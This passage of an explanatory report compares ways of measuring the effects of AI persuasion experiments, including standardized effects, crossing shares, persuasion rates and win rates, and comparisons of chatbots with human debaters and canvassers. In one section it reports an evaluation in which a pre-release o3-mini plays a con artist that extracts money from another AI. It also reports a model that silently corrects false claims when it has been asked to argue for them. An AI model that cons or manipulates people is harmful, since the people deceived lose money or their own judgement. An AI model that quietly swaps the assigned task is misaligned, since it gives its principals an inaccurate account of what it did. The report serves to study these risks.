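The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Researchers can average the raw answers and divide by the SD of the average, as in the table, or divide each answer by its own SD and then average the results. In the table's three-question example, the second method gives 0.40 instead of 0.49, because each question contributes 10 / 25 and the average isn't divided by its own, smaller SD. The methods section of Velez and colleagues describes the second method. If their three questions correlate at 0.7, and they didn't then divide by the SD of the average, their 0.36 would be about 0.40 by the first method (calculated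 here). That difference is small, but larger than the effect of their eight weeks of covert persuasion, 0.034.

### Which SD is behind the 1.15?

Costello and colleagues published unusually large standardized effects for their 2024 conversations with conspiracy believers. The first experiment's 16.8 points became a d of 1.15, and the second's 12.3 points became 0.79. Their main text doesn't name the SD, but dividing the points by d recovers it. It was about 14.6 points in the first experiment and 15.6 in the second. (The calculations in this part are made here, from figures published before the 2026 correction.)

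The confidence interval rules out three of the standard deviations (SDs) that could have been used to compute d. In the first experiment, the interval was 13.8 to 19.7, so the standard error was about 1.5 points. With 774 participants, 60% of them treated, that implies a residual SD of about 20. The SDs of the changes and of the pooled final ratings can't be smaller than the residual SD, because adjusting for first ratings only removes spread. Dividing by any of these three would have given a d of about 0.8 at most.

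That leaves the first ratings, or the final ratings of the control group, whose beliefs had hardly changed. An SD of 14.6 fits either, because the researchers had excluded everyone below 50, and ratings spread evenly between 50 and 100 would have an SD of 14.4. So the 1.15 is very probably the effect divided by the SD among untreated believers, who were all in the top half of the scale. With the running example's SD of 25, which is typical of a sample with all kinds of opinions, 16.8 points would be 0.67 SD.

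None of this makes the result wrong. The same paper's results for particular groups, however, show how poorly d can track movement on the scale:

| Group or topic | Effect in scale points | Published d | Implied SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rated their theory as extremely important to them | 5.8 | 0.53 | 11.0 |
| The 10% who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories generally | 9.1 | 0.53 | 17.1 |
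| A separate sample of less attentive survey-takers | 11.0 | 0.53 | 20.7 |
| Theories about fraud in the 2020 US election | 10.6 | 0.82 | 12.9 |
| Theories about COVID-19 | 11.8 | 0.73 | 16.2 |

The first three rows have the same d, but the inattentive survey-takers moved almost twice as far in points as the people for whom their theory was extremely important. Nearly all of those people probably start close to 100, which would explain the small SD in the first row. In the last two rows, belief in the COVID theories fell further in points, but the election theories have the larger d.

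The guide to Costello and colleagues' corrected data doesn't include a new d.

### The dispute over standardizing

Some statisticians think that researchers should avoid standardized effects. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this argument about epidemiology in *The Fallacy of Employing Standardized Regression Coefficients and Correlations as Measures of Effect*. A standardized effect depends on both how much a cause changes an outcome and how much the outcome varies among the people studied. Two studies can therefore report different standardized effects even when the cause changed the outcome by the same amount, or the same standardized effect when the amounts differed.

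Suppose a message raises agreement by 10 points in each of two towns. Opinions have an SD of 25 points in the first town and 12.5 in the second. The effect is 0.40 SD in the first and 0.80 SD in the second, so a careless reader would conclude that people in the second town are twice as easy to persuade. If the message had raised agreement by only 5 points in the second town, both effects would be 0.40 SD.

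Baguley's case for raw units, discussed in the previous section, rests partly on the same problem. Simpson (2017) took the argument further in *The Misdirection of Public Policy*. In education, governments and charities had published league tables that ranked teaching methods by average standardized effect. Simpson argued that researchers can raise the effect size by studying a narrower range of pupils, using a test closer to what was taught, or choosing a weaker comparison. If researchers do these things more often when studying some methods, those methods will rank higher even if they don't teach children any better. A league table of AI persuaders compiled from different papers would have the same weakness.

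The main argument for using standard deviation units is that researchers often have no other way to combine results. Of the twelve comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, nine used five-point scales, two used 101-point scales and one counted how often people complied. Some measured support for a policy, others the intention to do something, and others how persuasive people thought a message was. Averaging a 0.3-point effect on intention with a 4-point effect on policy support would not give a meaningful number.

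This reply is weaker than it looks for many experiments on AI persuasion. Eleven of those twelve outcomes were on rating scales that a researcher could convert to 0–100 with simple arithmetic. Dividing by an SD doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that the questions measure different things. An effect of 0.3 SD on how convincing people find a message is a different finding from an effect of 0.3 SD on what they believe.

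A better argument for standardizing is that how large a change is can depend partly on how spread out opinions are. If almost everyone rates a policy between 45 and 55, a shift of 10 points moves a typical person past most of the population. If opinions range from 0 to 100, the same shift moves them past far fewer people. A raw effect doesn't reflect this difference. But the argument only works if the SD describes a population that someone cares about, such as a country's voters. It doesn't justify dividing by the SD of people whom researchers selected for disagreeing, or by the SD of changes.

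When two studies use the same scale, it is usually safer to compare their results in scale points than in SDs. When they use different scales, a researcher can reduce the distortion by using one kind of SD throughout, preferably from a sample that wasn't selected for its opinions. If a paper reports the averages and SDs before and after the message, the number of people in each group, and the correlation between the two ratings, a reader can calculate every version of d in this section.

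### Small, medium and large

Many papers describe a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen proposed these values in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, first published in 1969, to help researchers decide how many participants they needed. That calculation requires guessing the effect size before the study begins, and many researchers had nothing to base a guess on.

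Cohen intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. His examples included differences in girls' heights, which were small between ages 15 and 16, medium between 14 and 18, and large between 13 and 18. He chose the exact numbers by his own judgement, and had used 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 in a 1962 paper. He recommended the labels only when researchers had no better basis for comparison. Lakens calls the values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with related findings instead.

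Findings from social psychology in general suggest that the labels are demanding for persuasion. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* cites a summary of a century of social psychology research in which the average effect was a correlation of 0.21. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.43 for two groups of equal size, which is just below "medium". The true average may be lower, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

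Before researchers tried AI conversations, attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories usually had smaller effects than that. Costello and colleagues cite an average of 0.16 across 273 earlier effects. In *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) found mostly small or very small effects for interventions that first put people in a particular frame of mind, for example by encouraging analytical thinking. Three comparisons in which researchers prepared people to resist persuasion tactics were among the more successful, with effects from 0.3 to 0.56.

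Against that background, the 0.36 SD effect that Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation about basic income is strong, although it falls between small and medium on Cohen's labels. Their covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD is far below "small", but they compare it with the effect of campaign adverts on how favourably people view a candidate, and campaigns spend heavily on adverts. They also note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. A label based on d alone doesn't account for how many people a message reaches, what it costs or how long its effect lasts.

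Researchers can replace the general labels with a ranking of effects from their own field. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how. For AI persuasion, someone would first have to express the effects in the same kind of standard deviation. The health chatbot's 0.63 uses the SD of changes, while the 1.15 for conspiracy believers very probably uses the spread of opinion among people selected for believing. If both were ranked as published, their positions would depend partly on which SD the researchers had used.

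## Shares of people who change sides

A campaign can't work out from an effect of 10 scale points, or 0.40 SD, how many more people now agree with it. To find out, researchers choose a cut-off on the scale, usually the midpoint, and count the people on each side. They can report the result as a crossing effect, a conversion share or a persuasion rate. In the running example, the same answers can give a crossing effect of 15.5 percentage points, a conversion share of 30% and a persuasion rate of 24%.

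### The crossing share

The crossing share is the share of people who end up on the message's side of the cut-off. The crossing effect is the treated group's share minus the control group's. In the running example, with a cut-off of 50, the effect is 50% minus 34.5%, or 15.5 percentage points.

If the answers follow a bell curve and both groups have the same SD, we can calculate the crossing effect from the averages:

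crossing effect = Φ((treated average − cut-off) / SD) − Φ((control average − cut-off) / SD)

Φ (phi) is the area under the normal curve to the left of a point, measured in SDs from the average. The treated average of 50 is at the cut-off, and Φ(0) is 50%. The control average is 10 points (0.4 SD) below the cut-off, and Φ(−0.4) is 34.5%.

The same message can have a very different crossing effect on people who start somewhere else. In each row below, it moves the average by 10 scale points and the SD is 25:

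| Control average | Treated average | Controls above 50 | Treated above 50 | Crossing effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 11.5% | 21.2% | 9.7 |
| 40 | 50 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 |
| 60 | 70 | 65.5% | 78.8% | 13.3 |
| 70 | 80 | 78.8% | 88.5% | 9.7 |

What matters is how many people stand near the cut-off. In the second row, each scale point around 50 holds about 1.6% of people, so a 10-point shift carries roughly 16% of them across. In the last row each point holds only about 1%, because most people are already well above 50. (That row is also the roughest. A bell curve with an average of 80 and an SD of 25 would put a fifth of people above 100, whereas real answers would bunch up near the top.)

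The spread of opinion matters for the same reason. If the SD in the running example were 12.5 instead of 25, more people would be just below the midpoint, and the same 10-point shift would move 28.8% of all people across it.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat neutral answers, which are common on five-step scales. Suppose 45 people in 100 disagree with a statement, 20 are neutral and 35 agree, and a message moves 10 of those who disagree to neutral. If neutral answers count as opposition, the crossing effect is zero. If they count as support, it is 10 percentage points. If they are dropped, agreement seems to rise from 44% to 50%, although the same 35 people agree. Dropping them is the worst choice, because the message affects who gets dropped.

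### Why conversion among opponents needs a control group

The conversion share is the share of initial opponents who end in support. It includes some people who were not persuaded but crossed the midpoint because their answers vary a little each time they are asked.

Suppose both groups in the running example began with an average of 40 and an SD of 25, and that first and final ratings correlate at 0.8. Out of every 1,000 people, 655 begin below 50. The bell curve then predicts these movements:

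| Out of 1,000 people | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Began below 50, ended above | 94 | 196 |
| Began above 50, ended below | 94 | 41 |
| Net gain in supporters | 0 | 155 |

Of the 655 opponents who received the message, 196 (30%) ended in support, compared with 14% of opponents in the control group, who had a chat about something unrelated. The message therefore probably did not convert all 196. Even if answers before and after the chat had a correlation of 0.9, about 10% of opponents in the control group would have ended in support.

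In the control group, 188 people switched sides, 94 in each direction, so the net change was zero. The treated group's net gain of 155 consists of 102 extra converts and 53 people who would otherwise have stopped being supporters. A conversion share leaves out those 53 people, even when researchers subtract the control group's share.

People are less likely to cross the midpoint by chance the farther from it they start. The conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* started so far above it that hardly any controls crossed. In a study whose opponents start at 40 or 45, far more controls would cross.

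### The persuasion rate

Economists who study adverts and news coverage often use a measure that adjusts for how many people were left to persuade. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced this "persuasion rate" in 2007 in a study of how the Fox News channel affected voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare experiments on shoppers, voters and donors:

persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

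Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups that do what the message asks, and e_T and e_C are the shares that received it. The last term, y₀, is the share that would have done it without any message. Researchers often can't observe y₀, so they use y_C instead.

In the running example, everyone in the treated group received the message and nobody in the control group did. The persuasion rate is therefore 15.5 / 65.5, or 24%. If only half of the treated group had read the message and the crossing effect were still 15.5 points, the rate would be 47%.

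These adjustments can turn a small effect into a large rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of letters that raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the treated group received a letter, and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

Persuasion rates can also reverse a ranking. If the running example's message took people from 70 to 80 instead of from 40 to 50, the crossing effect would fall from 15.5 points to 9.7, but the persuasion rate would rise from 24% to 46%, because only 21% of people were left to persuade. DellaVigna and Gentzkow reviewed an experiment with a similar reversal, in which a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. The number of purchases rose by 14% among occasional buyers and by 5% among frequent ones, but the persuasion rate, based on the share who bought anything, was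 4.3% for occasional buyers and 7.0% for frequent ones.

The name suggests that the persuasion rate is the share of people who act because of the message, among those who wouldn't have acted without it. Jun and Lee (2018) proved in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the formula gives this share if researchers assign people at random, everyone receives what they were assigned, and the message pushes nobody the other way. Under those conditions, the people in the treated group who act are those who would have acted anyway plus those the message persuaded, so subtracting the share of the control group who act leaves only the persuaded.

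Random assignment doesn't guarantee the last condition. Suppose the message in the running example won over 25 people in 100 and drove away 9.5. The crossing effect would still be 15.5 points and the formula would still give 24%, but the message would have persuaded 38% of those who weren't already on its side.

The formula has another problem when many people never receive the message. Jun and Lee show that the data then usually give only a range for the persuasion rate in the whole population. The lower bound is the crossing effect divided by the share not already persuaded, with no adjustment for exposure. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, although canvassers reached only about 28% of the households they were assigned. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Jun and Lee's lower bound is 4.3% for everyone and 8.6%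 for the people the canvassers could reach.

The usual formula can even give a rate above 100%. Jun and Lee applied it to an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*. The offer raised the share who regularly read a newspaper from 50% to 56%, and the share who voted Democratic by 5 percentage points. According to the formula, regular reading persuaded 110% of the people who weren't already going to vote Democratic. Jun and Lee's own estimate ranges from 7% to 63%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023), the published version of their paper, concludes that the usual formula often overstates the true rate.

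Non-voters complicate this experiment in the same way that neutral answers complicate a survey. If researchers count only the people who would otherwise have voted for someone else, the low end of the range rises from 7.1% to 9.8%.

Most experiments with AI persuaders avoid the exposure problem because participants have the conversation in the middle of a survey. The simple formula is reasonable if few people moved the wrong way. For *Just the Facts*, where 23.1% of treated believers and 1.5% of controls ended below the midpoint, it gives 22% (calculated here). This is close to the crossing effect because very few believers would have ended below the midpoint without treatment.

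A campaign may also want to know what share of its supporters the message persuaded. In the running example, half the treated group end up in support, and the message accounts for 15.5 of those 50 percentage points, or 31%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls this the "backward" persuasion rate and the 24% the "forward" rate. Both rates count the same persuaded people but divide by different groups.

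### The same experiment on two scales

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of chatbots by crossing effect. It reports two experiments with 19,145 participants from Prolific. The appendix also gives the results on the original five-step scale, so readers can see how reducing the answers to two categories changes the results.

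The first experiment, in August 2025, covered two issues. On immigration, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 43-second video of a human advocate for the same policy, and the control group watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The human video on that issue appeared as a blank page, so the researchers took a comparison from earlier work.

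The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Right after the conversation or video, participants rated the policy on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the main results, the researchers counted any degree of support for the message's position as 1, and opposition or indifference as 0. They had planned this before collecting the data and thought it made the results easier to interpret.

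On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the human video raised it by 13.5. (The paper prints these as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", which could easily be mistaken for tiny movements on the five-step scale.) On the full scale, the chatbots moved people by 0.569 steps and the video by 0.415, or 14.2 and 10.4 points out of 100. The chatbots' effect was therefore 50% larger than the video's when measured in shares of people and 37% larger on the full scale (both calculated here). However, the median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone could say in the 43-second video.

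The crossing effect depends heavily on where participants start. On the full scale, the chatbots were almost as effective on the minimum wage (0.519 steps) as on immigration (0.569), but their crossing effect was a third smaller (13.6 percentage points, compared with 20.3). Before the experiment, participants' average support for the higher minimum wage was about 4.15 on the five-step scale, while their average on tuition fees was 2.83, close to the middle. Someone who went from strongly supporting a $15 minimum wage to being neutral moved two steps but still counted as unpersuaded.

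Two of the models change places on the minimum wage depending on the measure:

| Model (first experiment, minimum wage) | Crossing effect (percentage points) | Movement on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 0.579 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 0.520 |
| Grok 4 | 12.7 | 0.460 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | 0.518 |

Grok 4 brought more people over to opposing the increase than GPT-4.1 did, but GPT-4.1 moved people further on average. Chance could easily explain either gap, since the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for each effect on the share of people who cross over and about 0.03 steps for each effect on the full scale. Even so, ranking the models by share would put GPT-4.1 last, while ranking them by movement on the full scale would put it almost level with Gemini.

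The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive. Across both issues and both directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a crossing effect of 18.7 percentage points, 20% larger than GPT-5's 15.6. On the full scale, its effect was only 2% larger (0.576 steps against 0.563). On the minimum wage alone, Claude ranked first in the share of people who crossed but third on the full scale, behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The full-scale figures for that issue are too uncertain to show that GPT-5 was better (Claude's standard error was 0.147 steps), but they make the ranking look less settled than the main results suggest.

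The choice of measure also affects a disagreement with earlier research. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that telling an AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instructions and found no overall advantage over simply telling the chatbot to persuade. On the two-way outcome, the instructions produced a larger effect on the minimum wage in both experiments, by less than 1 percentage point, and a smaller effect on immigration in both. On the full scale, they produced a larger effect in all four comparisons, by at most 1.6 points out of 100 (calculated here), compared with 2.3 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

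### What splitting a scale costs

When researchers reduce a scale to two categories, they treat an answer of 51 the same as an answer of 100. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) calculated in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* that splitting a normally distributed measure at the median leaves only 64% of the variance it shared with another measure. This makes a relationship about as hard to detect as discarding 36% of the participants would. The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the median.

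In the running example, with 400 people per group, the 10-point effect is 5.7 times its standard error. The crossing effect of 15.5 percentage points is only 4.5 times its standard error, which is about 3.4 points. To detect the crossing effect as reliably as the 10-point shift, the researchers would need about 630 people per group, or about 920 if the averages were 70 and 80.

The published standard errors in Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment fit this pattern. To make up for the precision lost by splitting the scale, the experiment would have needed roughly 1.6 times as many people on immigration, where opinions averaged near the middle, and roughly 2.2 times as many on the minimum wage, where the average was further from the middle (calculated here from rounded figures).

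Splitting a scale into two sides can hide a real difference. An earlier experiment with 5,267 participants, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign adverts on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. On the full five-step scale, the adverts moved people 0.059 steps further than the chatbot did, which was statistically significant (p = 0.018, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time). When the scale was split in two, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.896).

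Splitting a measure at the median can make a relationship look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people in which two measures had a true correlation of 0.10. In 41% of the samples, splitting one measure at the median made the correlation larger. Researchers who try both the split and unsplit measures and report the larger result will exaggerate their findings. This is a good reason to choose the outcome in advance, as Chen, Kalla and Le did.

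MacCallum and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely justify splitting a scale. Streiner's *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) allows it only when the answers are highly skewed or their relationship with another variable is not linear.

Voting arguably meets the second condition. If someone's agreement with a referendum proposal rises from 10 to 40, they will probably still vote against it, while a rise from 45 to 55 may change their vote. The first person adds three times as much to the average change, even though only the second affects the result. A campaign that has time for only one message in the last week should care about the crossing effect.

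But this argument depends on people changing their vote at the midpoint of the scale, and nobody in these experiments voted on college fees. People at 55 may not vote, or may choose a candidate for some other reason. If the vote is what matters, it is better to ask people how they would vote than to infer it from an agreement scale. Researchers should also report the full-scale result, because the person who moved from 10 to 40 now needs a smaller shift to change sides.

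### The cost of one more supporter

Campaigns can turn a crossing effect into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / crossing effect

If it cost $2 to give someone the message in the running example, each extra supporter would cost 2 / 0.155, or about $13.

Chen and colleagues used this method to compare chatbots with adverts. In the first of the two experiments in their 2025 paper, a three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for the lower tuition fees by about 13 percentage points. After five weeks, about 5 points remained, and the researchers used that smaller figure in their estimates.

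People in a survey have to watch the video, while viewers at home can look away. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That gave an effect of 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand viewings, each viewing costs $0.05, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

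The main difficulty with the chatbots was getting people to talk to them. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the AI. Paying people $1 to chat reduced this to $2.64, and a conversation on Prolific cost about $2.39. If every conversation had the full 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded voter was $74, $53 and $48 respectively.

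The comparison depends almost entirely on the two assumptions about how much of the effect survives outside the survey. The last three rows here are calculated from the published costs:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advert | Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | Chatbot, through Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert 1%, chatbot 100% (as published) | $100 | $74 | $48 |
| Advert 2%, chatbot 100% | $50 | $74 | $48 |
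| Advert 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 | $48 |
| Advert 14%, chatbot 14% | $7 | $526 | $341 |

If 2% of the advert's effect survives instead of 1%, the chatbots lose most of their advantage. At the experts' median of 14%, the adverts are several times cheaper. The last row probably makes the chatbots look worse than they are, because someone who chose to have a conversation is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But the published figures surely make them look better than they are. Chen and colleagues point out that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came through Meta, and they counted a Meta conversation even if the person typed only one message.

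The price also doesn't account for how many people a campaign can reach. Talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would produce about 5,500 extra supporters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and produce about 21,000 extra supporters, even under the 1% assumption.

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, where the range for chatbots is $48 to $75. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, repeated the comparison with $100 for traditional methods without mentioning the 1%, and Simon quotes the same prices. The "voters" in these figures are survey participants who changed their answer to a question about tuition fees. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether any of them voted differently.

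## Win rates and other comparisons with human persuaders

"AI beats humans at persuasion" can mean at least five things. To see how different they are, add a third group to the running example. The control group still averages 40. The treated group, which averages 50, talked to a human persuader. The third group talked to an AI about the same statement and averages 55, also with an SD of 25. Every row below describes the AI's lead of 5 scale points:

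| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI has a higher average effect | 15 scale points, against 10 for the human |
| A random person who talked to the AI ends up higher than a random person who talked to the human | 56% of the time |
| A reader who sees both arguments rates the AI's higher | 69% of the time |
| The AI outperforms other human persuaders too | more than 99.9% of them |
| The AI's effect is a multiple of the human's | 1.5 times |

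Each of the three percentages is the area under the normal curve up to the lead divided by the SD of whatever varies in the comparison. Opinions vary a lot between random people, so a 5-point lead is small by comparison. One reader's ratings of two arguments differ less (the 69% is based on assuming that the difference has an SD of 10). Human persuaders' average effects may hardly differ (the 99.9% is based on assuming an SD of 0.7, which comes from a real experiment described below).

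### The probability of superiority

The 56% is a probability of superiority. If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same SD, it depends only on d:

probability of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

The √2 appears because the calculation compares two people whose scores both vary. In the original running example, a random treated person scores on average 10 points above a random control person, and the difference between them has an SD of √(25² + 25²), or 35.4. Dividing 10 by 35.4 gives 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 61%. A d of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%.

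The probability of superiority can differ widely from the share of people the message persuaded. If the message moved everybody by 10 points, it persuaded all of them, but the probability of superiority is 61%, because many treated people started with low opinions and many controls with high ones. If it moved one person in five by 50 points and nobody else, the probability is 58%.

Comparing people who started with the same opinion removes some of this spread. In the example with the AI, if first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the probability of superiority rises from 56% to 59%. A reader therefore needs to know whether a published figure compares any two people or two people who started with the same opinion.

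### Paired judgements, Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

In many tests of AI persuasion, researchers show someone two arguments, ask which is more persuasive, and report how often each persuader wins, without measuring the person's own opinion. In one such test in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, people read two short political messages as if they had come across them on social media. They judged messages from OpenAI's o1 model more persuasive than those from GPT-4o 53.3% of the time.

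With more than two persuaders, raw win rates depend on who faced whom. A persuader that beats weak opponents 80% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time could finish with any win rate between the two. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each persuader a strength, s:

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 1.5 and B has a strength of 1, A should beat B 60% of the time. If B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly. Software calculates the strengths that best fit all the recorded wins and losses.

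Elo scores, which come from chess, express the same model on a different scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R is a persuader's score. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. o1's win rate of 53.3% would correspond to a lead of about 23 points (calculated here). Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a model with a score of 1,200 is not 20% more persuasive than one with 1,000.

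The model assumes that a single number describes how good each persuader is. This assumption fails if A argues better about immigration and B about taxes, or if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen AI models. It left out tournaments between models because a model's result depends on which other models take part.

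A win rate also measures how often one persuader wins, not by how much. If every reader found A's message very slightly better, A would win 100% of the time. OpenAI's system card reports frequent but small wins in a game called MakeMePay, where the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another AI that has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without its final safety measures obtained a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per successful con (calculated here).

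### What to do with ties and refusals

Ties can change a win rate more than a real difference between persuaders does. Suppose people in the original running example had answered on a five-step scale, each choosing the step nearest to their opinion. A random treated person would then score higher than a random control person 47% of the time, lower 27% of the time, and the same 26% of the time. Researchers could report this in three ways:

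| Treatment of ties | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures to win | 47% |
| Count each as half a win | 60% |
| Leave them out | 64% |

Counting ties as half a win is the best default. It gives 50% when two persuaders are equally good, and it stays close to the 61% from the full scale. If researchers leave ties out, the win rate rises as the scale gets coarser, even though nobody has become more persuasive. The 47% is especially misleading because it makes a message that worked look worse than no message.

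Refusals cause a similar problem in tests of AI models. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two of the nine tests, but it won none of the games in which it had to trick another AI into using a codeword, because it refused to play. Some models also refuse without saying so. When Dementaviciute and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write persuasively for false claims, it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

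A score that includes refusals helps predict what a released model will do, but it can't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone removed its safeguards. Measuring both requires two separate scores.

### Listeners, raters and AI judges

Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their answers after hearing an argument. Many comparisons with human persuaders instead rely on other people's judgments of the arguments. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, participants read messages about the HPV vaccine and rated how persuasive they seemed. The researchers concluded that GPT's messages were more persuasive than human-written ones, except on practical matters such as convenience. The ratings are evidence of which messages readers admired, but someone can admire a message without becoming more willing to get vaccinated.

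Replacing the rater with an AI saves money but adds another source of error. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight AI models on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The models were asked to play the poster and decide, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their mind.

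The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were also wrong in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33% (both calculated here from the error rates), so the choice of judge alone could more than double a persuader's success rate. All eight models were harder to persuade when they acted as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

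A missing delta is imperfect evidence, since the poster may not have read the reply. But the models' errors followed a pattern. Posters were more likely to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A persuader that optimized its arguments for an AI judge could therefore get worse at persuading people.

AI judges do much better at matching other raters. In one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' tests, an AI chose the more convincing of two arguments and agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time. Its kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models that Chen, Chen and Li tested had kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. The tasks and models differ, but the gap makes sense because recognizing a good argument is easier than predicting whether it will change a particular stranger's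 mind.

Partly for these reasons, a model that comes first in one test may do poorly in another. Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero. Refusals explain some of the disagreement, and the kind of task seemed to matter more than the scoring method.

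### AI against debaters and canvassers

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* avoid most of these problems, because the result depends on the listeners' own opinions. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added a follow-up survey. Across four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

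The human persuaders were chosen for skill or experience and had unusually good reasons to try hard. The researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary survey workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

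All of them moved people less than AI did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead (95% interval) | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 59% |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 56% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 57% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 55% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 55% |

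The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that listeners' final opinions have an SD of 25. The real SD is probably smaller because Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three questions, but even with an SD of 20, a 5-point lead would give only 57%.

The paper also reports AI's lead over elite debaters as 6.0 points. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with AI's average effect across three experiments, while the 6.0-point figure compares them with AI's effect in the same experiment. The 6.0-point figure is the closer comparison because the two groups of listeners took part at the same time.

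The researchers built a coaching tool that let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and read what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that the coaching improved the debaters' results but still left no debater better than the AI. But the improvement was only 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

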